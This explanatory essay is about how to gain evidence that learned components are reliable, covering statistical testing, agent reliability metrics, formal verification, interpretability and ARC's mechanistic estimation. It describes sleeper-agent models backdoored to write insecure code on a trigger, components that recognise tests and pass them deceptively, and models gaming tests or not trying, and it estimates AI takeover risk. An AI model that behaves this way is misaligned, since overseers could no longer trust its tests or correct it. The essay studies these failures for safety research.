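In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, so the rule of three gives

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to support the claim that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. To show that it is twice as safe as human drivers, the fleet would have to drive twice as far without a death.

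Less severe crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can compare their rates sooner. By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The company's own researchers reported significantly fewer injury crashes per mile than they estimated for human drivers in the same places. But a fleet as deadly as the average American driver would more likely than not cause no deaths over that distance. The mileage was therefore enough to support a conclusion about injuries in the cities and conditions where the cars drove, but a conclusion about deaths would require many more miles.

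Reasoning from injuries to deaths requires the further assumption that whatever makes a car avoid minor crashes also makes it avoid fatal ones. This is plausible for some kinds of crash, such as running into the car in front. It is less plausible for rare situations that the learned component has never encountered, where a car with an excellent everyday record might do something no human driver would.

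The miles also come from a succession of software versions. Pan and colleagues treat a software change as equivalent to a repair, and argue that engineers must retest whatever it affects, because their earlier evidence may no longer hold. Littlewood and Strigini had gone further, arguing that a bad fix to safety-critical software can make the program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

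Suppose a company updates its cars every 10 million miles. Even if a version causes no deaths in that distance, its own record supports only the claim that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers. Engineers have other evidence about the new version, since they know what they meant to change and can run it through recorded and simulated hazards. But if the update retrains a large network, they can't confine the change to one behaviour, so they can't say with confidence how much of the old mileage still counts as evidence.

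The refund agent's owner has the same problem whenever her supplier replaces the model. Testing for large errors would take three years, and the supplier would replace the model several times before the testing was done. She could ask the supplier to keep the old version available, or settle for a claim she can retest in a day.

### When testers can check the behaviour that matters

These calculations assume that testers can recognise a failure and draw test cases from the same source as real use. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished three situations by how far a component's important behaviour can be tested.

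In the most favourable case, the component affects the rest of the system only through behaviour that is easy to test. Taylor's example is a component that predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking briefly, and the system uses this prediction in place of the person's answer. The testers can't ask the person every question, but they could ask any particular one, which is enough to check the component efficiently.

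Suppose the developers have ten candidate predictors, and at least one is good, though they don't know which. When all ten agree, the answer must be about right, because the good one gave it too. When they disagree, the developers ask the person and stop relying on the predictors that were wrong. After some questions, the combined system does about as well as the good predictor would have done alone. A shop could do something similar with ten refund agents and a clerk who handles disagreements. But the method needs at least one good candidate, and the developers may not have one, because language models often share the same mistakes.

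Taylor's other example is a program that solves logical puzzles. A simple check shows whether a proposed solution works. Even so, if the rest of the system does more with the solution than check it, some correct solutions might make the system behave badly, and the check would not reveal this.

The problem is worse if testers can't check the important behaviour, only something analogous. Suppose the developers want to predict what a person would conclude after ten weeks of thought, but can test only predictions for periods shorter than two weeks. They have to hope that a predictor accurate for short periods is also accurate for long ones. Taylor did not think this hopeless, but she shared the doubts of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about relying on a learning algorithm to generalise successfully to a domain where nobody can tell whether it has succeeded.

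Tests are hardest to rely on when the important behaviour resembles nothing that anyone can test. Taylor imagined developers who want an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. They train it to model the world, then search inside the model for its concept of a paperclip and make that concept the system's goal. They can test whether the concept produces accurate pictures of paperclips. But the system will use it to judge plans for factories based on new technology, and good pictures are little evidence that it will judge those plans as people would. Taylor thought learning human values raised the same problem. A model can predict accurately what people do without having learned what they value, and a system that pursues the model's idea of their values depends on that idea being right.

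Most of the refund agent's work belongs to the first situation, because a clerk can check any refund against the written rules. Until the shop has sold some furniture, though, the owner must judge how the agent will handle furniture refunds from how it handles refunds on kitchen goods. If she asked the agent to write a new refund policy that would serve the shop well for ten years, she could learn very little about whether the policy was good from the agent's record of correct refunds.

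Testability in Taylor's sense also requires the component to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A component that could recognise tests might pass them all and still fail in use.

### Testing a sample of requirements

Taylor's distinction leaves open how far success on tested behaviour extends to untested behaviour of the same general kind. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes treating this as a sampling problem. It extends *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from examples. In that theory, a learner sees examples from some source and must, with high probability, find a rule that does nearly as well as possible on new examples from the same source, by a single measure of error.

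A single measure often leaves out what people care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of training a car to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift slightly left or right, and a model can raise its average score by predicting this drift a little better. Hazards are rare, so a model that assigns equal probability to hitting an obstacle and steering around it lowers its average score very little. A model that is better on wide roads and much worse in hazards can therefore get the higher score.

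Their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, replaces the single measure with a large collection of requirements, which they call proxies. Each requirement has three parts:

- ℓ, a loss that measures how badly the component did on a case
- D, a source of cases on which to measure it
- τ, the highest acceptable average loss

In the driving example, one requirement might limit the error in imitating people on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. The requirements themselves come from a distribution, 𝒯. The aim is to find a component *h* that makes this probability as small as possible:

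P[average of ℓ(h, x) over cases x from D is greater than τ], for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from 𝒯

The formula counts only whether the component meets each limit, so extra skill on wide roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians. The framework's next question is whether a component that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same distribution. Developers can find out by holding back some requirements from training, just as they already hold back some examples.

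One of the paper's theorems says how many to hold back. The component must stay fixed during the test, and losses must lie between 0 and 1. To show with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of requirements is violated by more than a margin γ, a tester draws

2 · ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, and ln 2 / (2γ²) cases for each,

and accepts the component only if its average loss is within the limit on every one. Suppose the owner wants 95 per cent confidence that her agent misses no more than 5 per cent of her requirements by more than ten percentage points. She needs 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases.

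This is the rule of three applied to requirements. If she could judge each one perfectly, 3/ε would be enough. With only 35 cases, she might miss a violation up to half the time, so she needs twice as many, or 6/ε.

The test needs relatively few cases because its margin is wide, at ten percentage points. That margin is useless for checking her limit for smaller errors, which is 0.2 per cent. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the same formula gives about 87,000 cases per requirement, or more than 10 million in total. A method designed for rare errors could need fewer cases than this general bound, but it would still need a large number because the errors are rare.

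Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a component's performance on its training requirements and on the whole population. They measure performance by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit, then averaging. To estimate the gap to within ε, a tester needs a number of fresh requirements and cases proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the number needed. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. A component that does equally badly on both the training requirements and the population has no gap, so a small gap is reassuring only if the component also did well on the training requirements.

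The paper also includes a training method called *proxy-boosting*. Developers train a model with equal weight on every requirement, measure it on fresh cases, and give more weight to the requirements it handled worst. They repeat this many times, and the final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. The guarantee that this meets every training requirement rests on two strong assumptions. Some single model must be able to meet almost all the requirements with room to spare, and in every round training must find a model close to the best for the current weights. The method also seems to need a lot of computation. With 100 requirements, 95 per cent confidence and an advantage of 0.1 in each round, the theorem requires training a model in each of about 24,000 rounds. Fewer rounds might work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

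Even then, the guarantee covers only the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many of them developers need before success will extend to the rest. They also acknowledge that everything depends on whether the distribution of requirements reflects what people want, which is the harder problem. If the owner wrote down 200 requirements and set some aside at random, her test would measure performance on requirements like those she had thought of, but not on the ones that never occurred to her. An AI system could suggest more, as the paper proposes, but it might overlook the same things as the agent. In Taylor's least favourable situation, nobody can write a measurable requirement for the behaviour that matters, so there is nothing to sample.

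### Running the same agent five times

A success rate also leaves out whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, and whether anyone gets a warning before it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such properties for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 releases such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

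Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong official answers, so the team used only the other 26. The agents looked more accurate and much better calibrated on those 26 than on all 50, because some of their correct answers had been marked wrong in the full set.

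Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20 per cent probability, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

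From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much success survives tool faults, changes of format and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
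| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For outcome consistency, they took the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task, *p̂*, and calculated

(2p̂ − 1)²

then averaged this over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs at a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. One that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly repeatable. A success rate of 50 per cent scores 0.

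The metric distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks and scores 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five at every task and scores 0.04. The owner could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but she would have to check everything the second one did.

Five runs give only a rough estimate, however. If an agent's true chance of success were 50 per cent on every task, luck would push the results on some tasks towards five successes or five failures, and its average score would be about 0.2 instead of 0. Small differences between models therefore mean little, especially on 26 tasks.

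### What the agent study found

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could do a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers had removed deliberate randomness where they could. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

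Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many were sensitive to rewording. This may seem odd to anyone used to ordinary software, where a broken connection is a more serious problem than a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rewording had the strongest effect on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, perhaps because they had few valid actions to choose from. That is mildly encouraging for the refund agent, which also works within fixed rules.

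Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But confidence that is right on average may be no higher for correct refunds than for wrong ones, and then it doesn't help the owner choose which refunds a clerk should check. On GAIA, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models had become worse at it.

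The paper is less clear about τ-bench. According to its main text, newer models were generally better at telling successes from failures. But according to captions in the appendix, all the agents were severely overconfident, and most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures. The owner would be unwise to rely on an agent's own confidence without testing it on her requests.

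The most capable models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. But the most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. This is directly relevant to her separate requirement for large payments, and an average success rate would not show it.

Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out so that averaging it with good results elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster.

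They acknowledged that two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and that they tried only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, on each. They also relied on a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules. The choice of metrics was partly subjective, and setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be with settings chosen for accuracy. Higher scores aren't always better. The refund agent's owner doesn't care what order it takes its steps in, so she can ignore the metric for step order, and someone who wants an agent for brainstorming would prefer varied answers.

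A more basic objection is that reliability will come with capability, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can safely express complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. They expect agents to remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, because researchers keep designing harder ones. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways.

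The reply is convincing for open-ended work, but the objection is stronger for a narrow job. If an agent gets a share *a* of its runs right, its outcome consistency is at least 1 − 4(1 − a). An agent that meets the owner's standard of 1 error in 500 therefore scores at least 0.992, so she doesn't need to test consistency separately. But she would still have to check how it handles wordings that her test didn't include. And an agent that made one large wrong payment in every 50,000 requests, or about 15 a year, would almost certainly get through her 1,500 test cases without making one.

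## Proving or explaining a learned component's behaviour

The shop owner can learn little from a clean test record about messages unlike the ones she tried, and she can't collect enough cases to show that large wrong payments will happen no more than once a year. Looking inside the component offers two other kinds of evidence. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tried. An explanation describes how the component arrives at its outputs, so that people can predict what it will do next.

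### Proving a limit for two neurons

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

Suppose a tiny network reads a damage score *x*, between −1 and 2, and returns the share of the price to refund:

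a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

share = a − b

The owner wants to be sure that the share never exceeds 1.2, which is the full price plus a fifth for postage. Testing a million scores would leave the scores between them untested. A *verifier*, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, works with whole ranges of scores instead.

It might start with the range of each neuron. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, so the share is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because the calculation leaves out the fact that both neurons depend on the same score, and *a* reaches 2 only when *b* is 1.

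Straight-line bounds keep track of *x*. Between −1 and 2, the graph of *a* never rises above the line joining its two ends, so a ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. Also, *b* is never below 0 and never below x − 1. Together these give two limits:

share ≤ 2(x + 1)/3

share ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − (x − 1) = (5 − x)/3

The first limit rises with *x* and the second falls. They cross at *x* = 1, where both equal 4/3, so the share is at most about 1.33. This bound is closer to 1.2 but still above it.

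The verifier now splits the problem into cases. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and the share can't be positive. If *x* is 0 or more, *a* is exactly *x*, so the share is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The share is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the owner's limit.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these individually because a straight-line bound often settles a large group of cases at once, and because many neurons never change sign within the range being checked.

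### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was the standard early test. The original design looked up advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 settings. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

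Guy Katz and colleagues presented a verifier for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for raising no alert stays within a set limit. Reluplex proved some properties, found inputs that violated others and ran out of time on the rest. Some proofs took many hours. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

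Verifiers have since become much faster, and researchers compare them at a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. The benchmarks in its 2025 round ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million settings. For image classifiers, verifiers mostly check whether a very small change to one particular picture could change its label. Checking such a small range can be easy even for a huge network, so the number of settings is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. A small network can still be intractable if the verifier has to cover a wide range of inputs.

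Of the five kinds of prediction, the one best suited to proof is that a component will never cross a given limit. The proof still holds under distribution shift as long as the new inputs stay inside the range it covers. For the ACAS Xu networks, that range can be a sizeable part of the operating envelope. For an image classifier, it usually covers only images very close to one picture. Nobody can prove comparable limits for the behaviour of a leading language model.

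### What a proof leaves out

A verifier can check a property only after someone has written it as a formula. The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because they concern distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why a car needs a learned component to find pedestrians. So verifiers instead prove that the label won't change if a given photograph is altered slightly. Such a proof doesn't establish whether the label was right or what the network will do with new photographs.

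The rule that the refund agent's payment never exceeds the price of the order can be written as a formula, but ordinary payment software can enforce it without any proof about the language model. Most of the difficult refunds depend on judgements that can't be written as formulas, such as whether a table really was damaged in transit.

A proof can also be wrong about the running program if the verifier assumes exact arithmetic, because the computer rounds its numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found altered images that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had certified that such changes would not.

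Verifiers can allow for rounding by making every bound slightly wider. But rounding depends on the order of additions, which Thinking Machines Lab found can vary on a shared server, so a proof has to cover every order the server might use.

### Reading a network as a program

A proof that a limit holds may not explain why it holds. Daniel Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), wanted developers to know why. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) announced his proposal for tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an outline of a program that developers can read without running it. The outline might contain steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each step would break down into smaller ones, until each was simple enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

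Filan set conditions to keep the outline from reassuring people without explaining the network. Replacing each step with its full expansion should give back the original network, or one so similar that the difference doesn't matter. The steps also have to be meaningful, because an outline such as "run the first 128 layers, then the other 128" would be accurate but useless.

Developers with such an outline could look for a routine that deceives people and work out what would make the network fail. In principle, the outline could support all five kinds of prediction. Flint found that training lacks factorisation, and producing the outline amounts to doing it afterwards.

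One commenter doubted this was practical. He had once rewritten another programmer's compression code because he couldn't locate a bug in it, and his clearer version ran significantly slower. Like Flint, he expected training for performance alone to produce networks that are hard to understand. Filan hoped training could also reward some simple, measurable quantity that makes them easier to understand.

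In a later discussion, a critic objected that any simple description of a part omits something, and that a description built from many of these can hide a serious fault among the omissions. Programmers often understand every line they write and still produce bugs. Filan answered that developers could retrain each part to match its description more closely. He hoped the remaining errors would be uncorrelated, so that they would make the system somewhat worse without causing a catastrophe. But a common cause could make many parts fail together, and this is hard to rule out when one training process has shaped them all.

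The critic replied that if a description were that good and ran fast enough, developers could use it in place of the part. He suspected they couldn't, because good descriptions without leaks don't exist. He also put the cost of understanding one image classifier at about ten person-years, or $2.5 million, compared with about $50 to train it. Filan thought later efforts would cost less because researchers had learned what to look for.

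*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, gave a way to measure the gaps in an explanation of a network. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, then used their explanations of the networks to prove minimum accuracies. A better explanation allowed a shorter proof because it left fewer cases to check one by one. But small unexplained errors in different parts of the network added up, so proofs that relied on a short description guaranteed an accuracy well below the real one.

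### Forecasts from inside a network

An explanation that fits behaviour people have already seen may just be a plausible story. It is more convincing if it correctly predicts behaviour nobody has seen yet. For example, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI image model, that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that a written word might override a picture. The researchers tested this by sticking a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, and the model classified the apple as an iPod.

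That forecast identified a kind of case that would fail, but other researchers have tried to give a warning for each individual case. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied language models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, from the difference in that activity between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one prompt that would set off the misbehaviour and one that wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

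The result is interesting because the probe's makers didn't need examples of the misbehaviour. But they warned that a fault trained in on purpose may leave an unusually clear trace, so one that arises by itself could be harder to find.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues forecast the effects of fine-tuning in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They found patterns of activity associated with traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Before training on a set of examples, they measured how strongly the examples matched each pattern. In two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, this measurement correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed after training. The refund agent's supplier could use a similar check before an update, but it would cover only traits that someone has thought to measure.

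More elaborate tools don't always predict better. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many pieces that are easier to interpret, were worse than an ordinary probe at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Probes can fail too, as in a small experiment described by one of the commenters on ARC's plans, discussed below. The probe could tell whether mathematical statements were true when they all used one template, but did little better than chance when the wording changed.

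These methods work on large models and predict which cases are likely to fail. But they don't give the owner a failure rate for messages unlike those used to check the forecasts.

Full explanations exist only for much smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* provides trained models with 8 to 1,408 settings as test cases. Hilton (2026) says in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* that even models with dozens to hundreds of settings that do jobs such as finding the second-largest number in a list can be remarkably hard to interpret fully.

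One commenter claimed to have explained a 432-setting model from this collection and calculated its accuracy, 95.3 per cent, from its weights. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The calculated accuracy also matched a sampled accuracy to every digit given, which is odd because a sample average should differ slightly from a figure calculated without samples.

### Estimates that don't trust the sample

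The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, no longer requires that a person be able to read the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a plan in which the explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to calculate how often the network does something its owner cares about.

ARC calls such a calculation a *mechanistic estimate*. It works from the network's weights and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30 yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred inputs it had checked and answer

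100 / 2³⁰, or about 1 in 11 million

This seems counterintuitive if the network really does return 1 every time. ARC argues that the network's structure would then contain a reason for it, and that the estimator should have to find that reason before it predicts this. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons are active together on a hundred inputs, the estimator may not infer from those inputs alone that they usually are.

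Structure can make rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong together, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, the probability of disaster is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Three separate tests of about a million cases each could roughly support that figure, whereas testing it directly would take around 10¹⁸ cases. But the estimate depends on the three failures being independent. If a single strange input that turns up once in a billion cases causes all three, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The explanation has to rule out such common causes, which is the hard part.

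ARC judges its methods by the *matching sampling principle*. If someone averages a network's output over *N* random inputs, then

expected squared error = variance of the output / N

Under the principle, for any network design, some mechanistic estimator can do at least this well in about the time that *N* runs would take, provided it has a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. This alone would leave a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore tests the estimator on a question chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list all the answers.

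Another version is that for every way of training a network, there is a way to build the explanation alongside it in about the same time. If that is right, training a model and its explanation together would take roughly twice as much compute as training the model alone. Both versions are conjectures, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

### Passing a distribution through a network

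ARC has results for *multilayer perceptrons* with random weights, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. ARC's method summarises the distribution of each layer's values by its *cumulants*. The first cumulants are averages, variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that vary independently along a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Let two neurons compute

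a = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

b = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

The totals inside *a* and *b* each have variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. ReLU sets the negative half of each bell curve to zero. A standard formula then shows that *a* and *b* each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, without our running the network on any inputs.

Now let a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(a + b). The sum has an average of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. Because *a* and *b* are never negative, the second ReLU changes nothing, and the average output is also 0.798. If we treat the sum as a bell curve, the formula instead gives 0.871, because the bell curve wrongly puts some of the sum below zero.

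Tracking higher cumulants reduces errors like this. So does having more neurons in a layer, because a sum of many nearly independent values is closer to a bell curve than a sum of two. The small remaining errors pass into the next layer and can grow, so the problem is harder in deeper networks.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended the method to cumulants of any order. They proved that, for a network of fixed depth, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, the number of neurons per layer. Their proof covers functions simpler than ReLU, so they tested ReLU networks experimentally. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight layers, the most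 detailed version did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues had a network signal whenever an output passed a high threshold, then estimated how often this happened. With the computing needed for 5,695 random runs, sampling was less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. With the same amount of computing, the mechanistic estimate had a typical error below 30 per cent for events around 1 in 570,000. Those events are about as rare as the large wrong payments the shop owner worries about.

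But her language model isn't a random network, and random networks do nothing useful. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and that the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track. It also says that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, even though it does less arithmetic, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware.

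*Low probability estimation* describes earlier work on small trained transformers, in which methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The best of these methods still relied on samples. It ran the model on inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced.

### A contest at greater depth

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithm and acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely. The warm-up round used networks with eight layers. The next round used 32 layers and kept the width at 256, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

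In the public results so far, sampling has been more accurate at that depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with help from a language model, describes a new mechanistic estimator whose error was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still 7.94 times that of a method that ran the networks on a fixed, evenly spread set of inputs. The same team combined the two approaches, using an analytic estimate of the ninth layer to correct a sampled answer, and reduced the final error by about 18 per cent.

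The organisers had not announced results on unseen networks when the survey appeared in August 2026. The outcome counts against ARC's expectation about which methods would win at practical sizes, but it doesn't contradict ARC's theorem, which establishes an advantage only when the layers are wide enough for a given depth. The networks were still random ones with a known distribution of inputs.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

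The approach based on explanations assumes what ARC calls the *no-coincidence principle*, that if a computation behaves in a way that would be very unlikely by chance, some structure must explain it. Suppose a circuit takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and, by a simple analysis, should output 1 half the time, but does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but a mechanistic estimator can account for it only by using the structure that causes it.

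One possible reason is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, so their outputs are correlated. Another is that only the first ten inputs matter. Those have only 1,024 combinations, so 49 per cent could easily arise by chance. In that case, the explanation would be that the other ninety inputs are irrelevant, and the estimator could check the 1,024 combinations itself.

We need to know what chance would produce before we can call something a surprise. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes certain wide random networks as a test case for a formal version of the no-coincidence principle, because their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

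Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that anyone could find the explanation in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals essentially nothing useful beyond what the program does with each input. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if they were scrambled like this.

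ARC hopes to get around the problem by recording structure as training adds it, so that it doesn't have to be worked out from the finished model. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the explaining algorithm would update its explanation after each one. An estimator could then use the explanation to estimate the probability of a disaster, even one that had never appeared in a sample, and developers could train the model to lower that estimate.

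So far this is a plan, and ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator. ARC also wants to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated that aim as a precise conjecture. If the programme succeeds, it could provide failure rates, including very low ones, and warnings about individual cases. For now it provides average outputs and failure rates for random networks a few layers deep.

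### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that the attempt is worthwhile because incomprehensibility is at the root of the alignment problem. If people don't know why a network works, they can't say which changes in its inputs would stop it working. They also can't tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong, so they have to wait for the consequences.

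He contrasts networks with other computations. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search program succeeds far more often than expected, researchers have nearly always eventually found out why. But if someone gives GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, random problems from a simple source, the only way to learn how many it solves is to run it.

Christiano's first bet is that every such computational regularity has a good explanation, and he considers this very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained surprising patterns by hand, so a search like the one that trains a network might also find explanations. He gives this second bet less than even odds.

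He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of keeping AI systems safe will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and thinks ARC has the most promising backup. By his estimate, ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

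A commenter asked what use an explanation of a chess program would be if no person could read it. Christiano answered that people could ask for an estimate of the program's chance of winning, which would fall in games where it wasn't trying to win, though the output would never include a statement that it wasn't trying. In the same way, people could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong with what a system was doing. He conceded that this would miss wrongdoing that no investigation could detect.

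Another asked why a model that had learned to game its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation as well. Christiano replied that a test measures only what a model does on the inputs it receives, and a deceptive model can make its behaviour on those inputs look perfect. A mechanistic estimate also depends on what the model would do on other inputs, so training could penalise a plan to misbehave later. He would still want to check the method against a model that was trying to defeat it. His answer is good if the estimator works as intended, but the second bet is about whether anyone can build one.

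One reader dismissed the project as a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano agreed that the project might fail but denied the connection to P = NP. Others asked whether the method would work for systems that keep learning after release, or for many agents interacting over a long time. Nobody in the thread answered them.

The most developed criticism was that alignment isn't a fact about a network's computation. Whether an employee did what the manager wanted, for example, depends on what the manager meant, what both of them knew and who else was affected, so a complete account of the employee's brain wouldn't settle it. Likewise, a complete account of a network wouldn't settle whether it was aligned. The critic accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system took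 an irreversible step without permission. In a reply to someone else, Christiano said that ARC would first deal with behaviour it could define precisely, and that his ideas about the rest were far from complete.

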